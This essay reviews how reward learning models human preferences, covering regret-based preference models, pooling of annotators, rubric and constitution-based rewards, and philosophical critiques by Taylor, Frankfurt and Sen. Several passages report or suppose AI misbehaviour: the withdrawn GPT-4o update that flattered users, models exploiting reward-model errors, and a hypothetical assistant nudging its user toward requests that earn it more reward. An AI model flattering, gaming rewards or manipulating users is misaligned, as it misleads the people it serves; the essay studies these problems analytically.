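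V is the total reward that someone would collect from a state by acting perfectly from then on. Suppose a van loses 1 unit per step and is five steps from its destination, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other, two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. But the first clip ends at a state worth −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends at a state worth −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model gives the first clip a 98 per cent chance of being preferred, and most readers would probably prefer it too.

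When results depend on luck, Knox and colleagues change the formula to exclude its effect. A judge who looks at decisions may prefer a clip of someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket to a clip of someone who won the lottery, while a judge who looks only at outcomes prefers the clip of the win.

The two models were compared on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who were taught the rewards in a delivery game and then asked to compare clips of it. People who had misunderstood the game were excluded. The average loss was 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 54, 57 and 50 per cent for the choices people made. Regret was clearly better, but both models left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

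The regret model also gave better results when a program learned a reward function from the preferences, especially if it had few of them. With more data, both models led to nearly perfect driving. But this comparison included a second batch of clips that the researchers had collected to help the total-reward model. Without it, the total-reward model produced driving worse than random.

Regret is the sum of the advantages of a person's actions with the sign reversed, so this result fits what MacGlashan and colleagues found with the dog trainers. In both experiments, people seem to judge decisions with their later consequences in mind. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if a program treats such judgements as judgements of total reward. The program would learn something closer to an advantage than a reward, and then try to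 plan ahead using numbers that already include the judge's view of later consequences.

The regret model's own weakness is that it assumes people can recognise a good decision, which becomes less likely as the task gets harder.

### What pooling does to a minority

Even if each annotator were perfectly consistent, a single reward model would have to combine the preferences of people who want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or a passing mood or bias.

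They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, and a company that asks users whether they want to read about a grant for students from poor families. Most users are well off and would rather read something else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 per cent of users gain 1 from the other content and nothing from the grant, while 20 per cent gain 10 from the grant and nothing from the other content. The grant is worth 2 on average and the other content 0.8. But comparisons record only which answer each person prefers, not how much it matters to her, so the other content wins 80 per cent of them and the reward model scores it higher by ln 4, or 1.39.

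Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual method ranks outputs by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. If every pair is equally common in the data, an output's Borda count is its average chance of beating the others. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. Answer B beats A only 40 per cent of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70 per cent, and the machine learns to give B even though a majority prefers A to B.

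A would win if C were not among the answers. This is surprising for a method based on Bradley and Terry's formula, because in Luce's theory the odds between two options don't depend on a third. But the formula describes one chooser, and the method fits a single scorer to a group in which nobody chooses as that scorer does.

The majority could also make A win by lying about its ranking. If it ranked the answers A, C, B, the average for B would fall to 40 per cent, and A would win with 60. One paid contractor among many has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

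Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. However, they show that the ranking is correct if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option. This condition may describe tired annotators fairly well, but it doesn't fit the students.

Their remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. On a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots, a standard model trained on both kinds of judgement preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of the prompts. The new model did so for 13 per cent when using a score near the bottom of each answer's range, but for 32 per cent when using the average score, so the improvement came from caution about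 disputed answers. With the lower scores, the new model was 66 per cent accurate in judging helpfulness, against 68 per cent for the standard model.

### Training the judges

When people don't fit the model, researchers can change the model or change what people do. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used the delivery game again and tried to get people to judge clips by total reward or by regret.

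In one experiment, researchers showed people the total reward or the regret of each clip, without telling them to use it. People's judgements moved significantly towards whichever number they saw. This method wouldn't work in practice, because a researcher who could calculate either number would already know the reward function. In another experiment, the researchers therefore taught people to work out total reward or regret themselves, with ten people in each group. Both groups followed their lessons. When people learned in one game and judged clips of another, only the lessons about total reward had a clear effect, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate.

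The researchers also tried changing only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people's answers slightly but significantly towards total reward. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect, possibly because people already judged the paths mostly on that basis.

Answers that fitted the preference model more closely didn't always produce a better reward function. People who had been taught to judge by total reward in the same game gave answers that closely fitted the total-reward model, but the program learned less well from them than from the answers of people who hadn't been taught. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that some reward functions are hard to tell apart under that model.

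Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They could separate the two because they had taught every participant the rewards of the game. An annotator who compares two replies to a grieving user has not been taught any such rewards, and guidelines that tell her what to look for may partly create the preference they are supposed to help her express. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people who know they are training a machine sometimes override their own judgement to teach it the norms they think it should have. They suggest treating annotators' answers as survey responses, which depend on the wording of the question, rather than as observations of a stable underlying preference.

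They also point out that most language model training has treated an answer as a single step, in which case total reward and regret lead to much the same judgements. The difference matters more in long tasks, where someone may have to judge one stage before anyone knows how the task will end.

### What laboratories reward now

By 2025, human comparisons had become one source of reward among several. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model called R1-Zero with rewards assigned by a program. The model got a reward if its answer to a mathematics problem was correct or its code passed the tests, and another for putting its reasoning in the right format. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during training.

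DeepSeek's algorithm compares several answers to the same question, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. This involves no model of a person and is closer to Thorndike's puzzle box, where the door opened for any cat that pulled the loop. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because it found that a system in large-scale training may exploit their errors. It later used them to train the full R1 model to give helpful answers to everyday questions, which have no answer key.

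Several laboratories now judge answers to such questions with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model (December 2025), a language model scores answers to general questions, using a separate rubric for each prompt. In Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (July 2025), the model compares its own answers in pairs against rubrics, some of which people wrote.

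As an invented example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advice to call an ambulance, 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −4 for recommending a drug without mentioning its risks. An answer that does the first and the last gets 1 point. Someone has to decide that these things belong on one scale and what each is worth. Like Sutton and Barto's designer, she fixes the reward beforehand, and the weights are not inferred from her behaviour.

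Written principles work similarly but leave more to the judge. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model used a principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful answer, to choose between two answers. A reward model then learned from these choices and from human comparisons for helpfulness. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Much of the document consists of reasons for its guidance.

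When a reward model learns from an AI system's choices, it may still use the Bradley-Terry model, but the noisy chooser is now a program. The choices show how the program applies a text, and need not reveal what any person wants. The people who matter most are those who wrote the text. The text may contain mistakes, and the program may misapply it, but the scores alone don't distinguish these errors.

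Some current training methods still model people as reward maximisers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) lists human and AI feedback among the model's training methods. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 (May 2025) describes three kinds of reward: fixed rules, a model that compares answers with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. The larger American laboratories publish little about how much weight they give each source.

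The relative weights of reward signals can matter a great deal. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The ratings probably showed accurately which answers users liked, but they didn't record why.

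## Reward and the reasons people give for what they do

People can often explain why they like an answer, regret a purchase or take a different way home, and their explanations include reasons, commitments and values as well as likes and dislikes. Between 1964 and 1977, Charles Taylor, Harry Frankfurt and Amartya Sen each argued that accounts of people based only on preferences or past rewards leave out something important. None of them was writing about inferred reward functions, which came later, so we have to ask of each argument what a scalar reward would miss and whether adding another term to it would help.

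### Acting for the sake of something

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the philosopher Charles Taylor defended explanation by purpose against Hull, Skinner and other behaviourists. He held that explaining an act by its purpose means saying it happened because the situation required it for some goal. An observer can check whether the behaviour changes when the goal requires something different, so this kind of explanation doesn't assume a hidden force called a purpose. Taylor thought that only evidence could settle whether animals and people behave in this way, and that behaviourists had failed to explain the evidence without appealing to purposes.

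A reward model is closer to Taylor than to Skinner here, because a planner that maximises expected return also does what the situation requires to achieve an end. But Taylor added that people act under a description. Suppose the woman's longer way home follows a river. To her, avoiding the bakery and enjoying the river are different actions, although both take her along the same streets.

A reward that depends only on streets can't distinguish these actions, but an extra term can. We could give her 4 units for walking by the river, or 4 for not passing an open bakery. If the bakery closes for a fortnight, she stays by the river under the first reward and goes back to the short route under the second. But the observer has to think of the right term first, and the easiest way to find it is to ask her. Taylor, in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, takes up an older view that explaining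 people requires interpretation, which means trying to make sense of something confused, as a reader does with a difficult text.

### Wanting to want

Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) compares three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to stop, and he wants the second desire to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls wanting to act on a particular desire a second-order volition. The willing addict is happy to act on his craving, and would try to restore it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt thought that having second-order volitions is essential to being a person.

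If all three addicts take the drug every day, an observer will infer the same high reward for each. He could distinguish them by including the craving in the state and adding a reward term for each day of craving, set at −5 for the unwilling addict, +5 for the willing one and 0 for the wanton. The unwilling addict would then have a reason to take a pill that removes the craving, and the willing one would have a reason to refuse it. The observer can therefore use the added term to predict behaviour, but only where people can choose between motives. The woman's detour may be such a choice. On the first ten evenings, she had shown her conflict only by saying that she regretted the pastries.

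The sum still treats whichever action has the highest total as what the person wanted overall, whereas the unwilling addict thinks his stronger desire defeated him. To represent his view, we need one function for what drives him and another for how he would like to act, and a machine that helps him needs a way to determine which one to follow.

Frankfurt's theory favours the second, but the philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire has no special authority just because it concerns other desires. A woman might want not to want pastry only because an advertisement had made her ashamed of her body.

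### Choosing against one's preference

In "Behaviour and the Concept of Preference" (1973), the economist Amartya Sen complained that revealed preference had led his colleagues to neglect asking people what they want. He used the prisoner's dilemma to show how choices can mislead. In a version with made-up payoffs, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. But if both act as if they cared about each other, they cooperate, and both get more of what they actually want than if neither had. An observer who inferred their preferences from this behaviour would wrongly conclude that they cared about each other.

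In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick, your wish to stop it is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to act, your wish to stop it is commitment. In Sen's example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and is upset when the second takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken, and he answers, "The smaller one, of course." The second then asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. The first boy's anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple out of politeness, not because he was happy for the other boy to have the large one.

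An observer can try to capture this by adding w times the other player's payoff to a player's own. If w is 0.7, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1, compared with 5 for refusing. Cooperating with someone who refuses is worth 3.5, compared with 1.7 for refusing too. This reward explains why a woman always cooperates, and it may be right if she acts from sympathy. But if she cooperates because she thinks people ought to, a robot that used this reward to manage her money could act against her wishes, since it would spend £100 of her money to give a stranger £150.

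The observer could instead give her a bonus of 3 for cooperating, which fits her play equally well. But then letting someone exploit her is worth 0 + 3, which is better than not playing, so the robot would enter her in games against cheats. A penalty of 3 for refusing to cooperate also fits her play, and wouldn't lead the robot to do this. So an added term can reproduce the choices her commitment leads her to make in this game, but those choices don't determine which term to add. Knowing her reason for cooperating would help the observer a great deal in choosing one.

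Sen also denied that people always benefit from what they choose. If the reward includes a term for keeping promises, someone who keeps a ruinous promise counts as better off for having kept it. This does no harm when the reward is used only to predict her choices, but it may when a machine treats her reward as her welfare. Sen proposed ranking whole rankings of outcomes, so that someone could have a selfish ranking and wish she had a less selfish one.

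### Strong evaluation

*Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* traces Taylor's best-known idea about agency, strong evaluation, to his essay "Responsibility for Self" (1976), which he later revised as "What is Human Agency?". Taylor built on Frankfurt but thought that ranking one's desires wasn't enough. A person evaluates weakly when she considers how much she wants each thing, and strongly when she judges the desires themselves as, for example, noble or base, courageous or cowardly.

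One of Taylor's examples is someone trying to eat less cake. He may reason that cake raises his cholesterol and will prevent him from enjoying other things, or he may think it degrading for his appetite to rule him. These reasons can lead to the same choices, but a pill that cancelled the effects on his health would remove only the first. An observer who included separate terms for health and self-respect in a reward function could therefore tell the two reasons apart, so a reward function can represent Taylor's distinction.

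A weighted sum, however, implies that enough cake would make up for any loss of self-respect. Some people might agree, but others give self-respect absolute priority, which a single Markov reward can't generally express. Taylor also believed that describing what we value can change it. The woman may at first call her pastry a weakness, then later see it as a comfort after a hard day and stop regretting it. An observer can let the weights change over time, but to predict when they will change, he would need to follow her thinking.

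### How well people know their reasons

All this assumes that people know something about why they act. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that they often don't. They asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but 12 per cent of shoppers chose the leftmost pair, 17 per cent the second, 31 per cent the third and 40 per cent the rightmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

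In other studies, people's accounts of what had influenced them resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only read about the situation. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with general theories about what causes such behaviour.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that some of these tests were unfair, because the effect of position is visible only when many shoppers are compared, and each shopper knew only her own choice. Nisbett and Wilson also limited their claim, accepting that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. So the woman may be wrong about why she buys pastries, perhaps because she overlooks the smell from the shop, and still be right that she regrets buying them.

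Choice-blindness experiments are more troubling. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The participants then explained each choice with the photograph in front of them. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials, and in no more than 26 per cent when later reports of suspicion were included. Some explained their choice by features, such as earrings, that the face they had originally chosen lacked. In a later study, 180 supermarket customers tasted jams or smelled teas, and detected no more than a third of the swaps.

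These results don't show that choices are better evidence than words. An observer who applied the softmax rule to the stocking choices, with β = 1, would infer that the right-hand pair was worth 1.2 units (ln(40/12)) more than the identical left-hand pair. Johansson's group also found that after a swap, people became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected.

A mistaken reason can also be useful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that reasons can justify an action even if they didn't cause it. A shopper who says she chose the right-hand stockings for their finer knit is wrong about the cause. But she has told us that she thinks the knit matters and position doesn't, so someone buying stockings for her should look at the knit.

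### Desire without self-description

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we often predict what something will do by taking the intentional stance. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, and expect it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that having beliefs and desires just is being reliably predictable in this way. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether the woman *really* has a reward function if assuming one is the best way to predict her.

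But her words are behaviour too. A reward function fitted only to her purchases may predict that she'll recommend the bakery to a friend, but it won't predict that she'll complain about having gone there. Dennett also accepted that two interpretations could work equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. This is a bigger problem for a robot that must decide whether to buy her a pastry than it is for a theorist. The stance does rule out the idea that she is minimising her reward, but only because it assumes that she is fairly rational.

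In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argued that to want something for its own sake is for the brain to treat it as a reward, which means using it to produce a learning signal. Desire usually leads to action and pleasure, but on his theory these are only effects.

In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan makes the case for this. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures that can't move but hope for sunshine, so desire may not require any tendency to act. It may not require pleasure either. In a 1991 study, heroin addicts pressed a lever 3,000 times for a dose of morphine that subjects in a separate study had rated as worthless, much as the cocaine users kept pressing for a dose they called worthless.

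Evidence for the learning signal comes from rats that heard a tone and then received stimulation in a brain region that releases dopamine. Their hearing areas reorganised to process that tone better, but not when the experimenters blocked the dopamine receptors.

If Schroeder is right, neuroscientists might one day find out what someone wants without relying on her choices or her explanations. But his theory depends heavily on the role of dopamine in learning, which researchers have long disputed. And even if neuroscientists found that pastry is a reward in the woman's brain, they wouldn't know whether she is glad to want it, since Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts could have the same learning signal.

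Julia Haas, in *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind*, points out that Schroeder's theory leaves out things we want only as a means. She proposes that to want something is to attribute reward or expected value to it, not necessarily with awareness. Grinding coffee beans isn't rewarding, but it has expected value because it leads to coffee. Similarly, the woman can want to take the long way home without enjoying the walk. Haas suggests that these technical notions might eventually replace the everyday notion of desire, and hopes they would help with puzzles such as weakness of will.

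Haas also discusses a difficulty that Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield call the paradox of reward. Animals don't receive points from the world as players do from a video game, so they have to assign rewards to what they sense. One of their suggestions is that people set themselves goals, such as getting married, and that the reward depends on how far they are from the goal. If so, asking someone about her goals would be a good way to learn about her reward function, and self-description and reward would be less opposed than they seem.

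Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports a 2023 discussion in which Haas and Sutton considered the idea that we pick up our litter partly because other people reward us with approval. We could test this by watching someone alone on an empty beach. If she still picks up her litter, a defender of the idea can say that she has learned to reward herself. But if he would say that about anything she did, he hasn't explained why she picked up the litter.

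### In defence of choices

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended relying on choices alone in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008). They argue that economists and psychologists ask different questions. An economic model predicts choices, such as how many pastries people will buy at a higher price. It doesn't describe brains or feelings, so a brain scan can't refute it. They also don't want economists to act as therapists who tell people what would make them happier.

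This is a good defence of a model that predicts a bakery's sales. It is less helpful to a designer whose robot has to serve one customer, because her purchases and her detour seem to call for different kinds of help. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that the detour is a choice too, and that a better model of choice would explain both. They had published one in 2001, in which people choose between menus as well as between the items on them. The value of a menu A is

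W(A) = max_x [u(x) + v(x)] − max_y v(y)

Here x and y range over the options on the menu, u(x) is how much she would want x if she could commit herself in advance, and v(x) is how tempting it is. Suppose a pastry has a u of −2 and a v of 3, and going without has 0 for both. On the short way home she buys the pastry, because −2 + 3 is more than 0, and the menu is worth 1 − 3 = −2. On the long way the only option is to go without, which is worth 0. She should therefore take the long way if the extra walk lowers its value by less than 2.

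If the pastry's v is only 1, she resists it, because −2 + 1 is less than 0. The menu is then worth 0 − 1 = −1. The lost unit is the effort of resisting, and she'll still accept a slightly longer walk to avoid it. In this model, an extra option can make her worse off even if she never takes it.

An observer can therefore learn of her conflict without interviewing her if they see her choose between menus. The observer saw no such choice on the first ten evenings. Frankfurt's unwilling addict may never get the chance to choose a menu without the drug.

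### What people read and what they want to read

Social media companies have plenty of data on what people choose from what they are shown. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether the algorithm gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, answering yes, indifferent or no.

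| What the researchers measured | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones |
|---|---|
| Hostility the author expressed towards the other political side | 0.24 higher |
| Anger the author expressed | 0.47 higher |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | 0.75 higher |
| Whether users wanted such tweets | 0.06 higher |
| Whether users wanted such tweets, political tweets only | 0.18 lower |

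The differences are measured in standard deviations of users' average scores for the most recent tweets. Overall, users slightly preferred what the algorithm chose, so Twitter did learn something from engagement about what they wanted. They liked its choice of political tweets less, although Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline from the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines, so people's considered answers were also biased.

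The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per user, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Some participants may also have said what they thought they should want.

Other researchers found the separation in people's choices as well as their words. In a 2022 study, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let smartphone users set limits on their future screen time. Many did, and their screen time fell substantially. Using an economic model, the researchers attributed 31 per cent of social media use to self-control problems. Like the woman's detour, a limit removes an option that the person expects to take but would rather not.

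Someone may use an app she wishes didn't exist because other people use it, not because she lacks self-control. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported that college students would, on average, have needed $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if other students stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to give it up. An individual student can be rational to stay, much as each player in Sen's game is rational to refuse. Her daily use shows that she prefers being on TikTok to being the only one who isn't, but it doesn't show that she is glad TikTok exists.

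### When a system drifts

Suppose that the engagement a post gets from a user is the sum of how far she endorses it and a separate pull, such as outrage. If the company ranks posts by engagement, each extra unit of engagement brings on average

(σ_e² + c) / (σ_e² + σ_p² + 2c)

units of endorsement. Here σ_e and σ_p are the standard deviations of endorsement and pull, and c is their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to go together. If they are independent and vary equally, the figure is a half. If pull varies three times as much as endorsement, it is only a tenth. If pull varies twice as much and has a correlation of −0.6 with endorsement, it is about −0.08, so the posts at the top will be ones she endorses slightly less than average. Something like this may have happened with Twitter's political tweets.

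The effect can then grow as authors learn what the system promotes and write more of it. As Milli and colleagues note, users are also more likely to follow accounts that appear in their timelines, so in time even the newest-first timeline will reflect the algorithm's choices. The company may see engagement rise throughout, and if it measures only engagement, it has no reason to suspect a problem.

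Drift is much less likely if people choose deliberately, soon find out whether they chose well, and can easily correct the system. A driver who asks for a quick route and gets a slow one will notice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scalar rewards in fairly narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort.

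They warn that combining many such settings creates a new problem, even if the system has the right reward for each. Suppose an assistant can get a reward of 0.9 a day when its user asks for summaries and 0.4 when she asks for help with a difficult negotiation. If it maximises the total reward over all days, it has an incentive to persuade her to ask for summaries.

Some designers look for better behavioural evidence instead of asking people. Milli and colleagues cite a recommender system by Arpit Agarwal and co-authors that tracks when users return to a site, on the theory that a return visit reflects a more considered preference than a click. This seems a sensible improvement, but people also return to things they wish they didn't want, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does.

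### Models that include reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates her options separately by each value that matters to her, such as health, pleasure or honesty. She then tries to combine these evaluations into a preference, in a way that may depend on the context. Finally she decides what to do. The second stage can leave some options unranked, as when someone must choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom.

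In this model, the woman could value pleasure and self-respect in the same way all day but combine them differently in the shop. That would explain her regret without assuming her values keep changing. The paper proposes this model but doesn't test it on anyone's decisions. The model's flexibility could also be a weakness, because an observer who can choose the values, how people combine them and how they decide can probably fit almost any behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think assuming people make sensible use of limited time and attention would narrow the possibilities. For general-purpose assistants, they propose going further and replacing the user's preferences as the target with standards for a good assistant that the people affected would negotiate.

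Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked people directly about their values. They take from Taylor the idea that values are criteria we use in choosing and don't treat merely as means. If you are looking for a restaurant where you can meet an old friend, you care whether it is open and whether it allows an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses a value.

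In their study, each member of a representative sample of 500 Americans picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, about abortion, a disobedient child or the weapons used in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. GPT-4 interviewed the participants about what they would pay attention to in answering, and summarised each person's value on a card that the person could edit. It also wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether they had become wiser. The result was a network of 85 values, with 100 links from less wise values to wiser ones.

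Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. These figures show that people liked the process, which matters if they are to accept its results. The figures are weaker evidence that the cards were accurate. In 2012, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed some of the answers 160 people had given to a survey on moral issues, and 69 per cent accepted at least one of two reversed statements as their own. Klingefjord and colleagues could check their method similarly by giving some participants a card based on another person's interview.

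Klingefjord and colleagues did test whether values collected for one question also suited the others. Participants endorsed 38.2 per cent of the cards from their own question and 38.3 per cent of those from other questions. The values may transfer well, or people may approve of any values that sound sensible. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4's stories may have swayed people's judgements of wisdom. They had not yet evaluated a model trained on the network, so the study doesn't show whether such a model would treat anyone better.

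In 2025 Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Lowe, Klingefjord and others combined these approaches in a proposal for "thick models of value", which is a research programme rather than a tested method. These models would distinguish lasting values from passing preferences, and would apply to institutions as well as AI systems.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences have several layers and that people partly construct them through interaction, including with AI systems. This is a difficulty for any method that takes people's preferences as given, whether it learns them from choices or from interviews. When a system satisfies the preferences people express, it may be respecting those people, or it may have changed what they want.

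Suppose an assistant persuades the woman that a pastry on the way home is nothing to regret. She goes back to the short route, buys one most evenings and says she is content. What she buys now matches what she says, but this doesn't show whether the assistant helped her think more clearly or wore her down. To find out, we would have to look at how it persuaded her and whether she still approved once she knew how it had done so.
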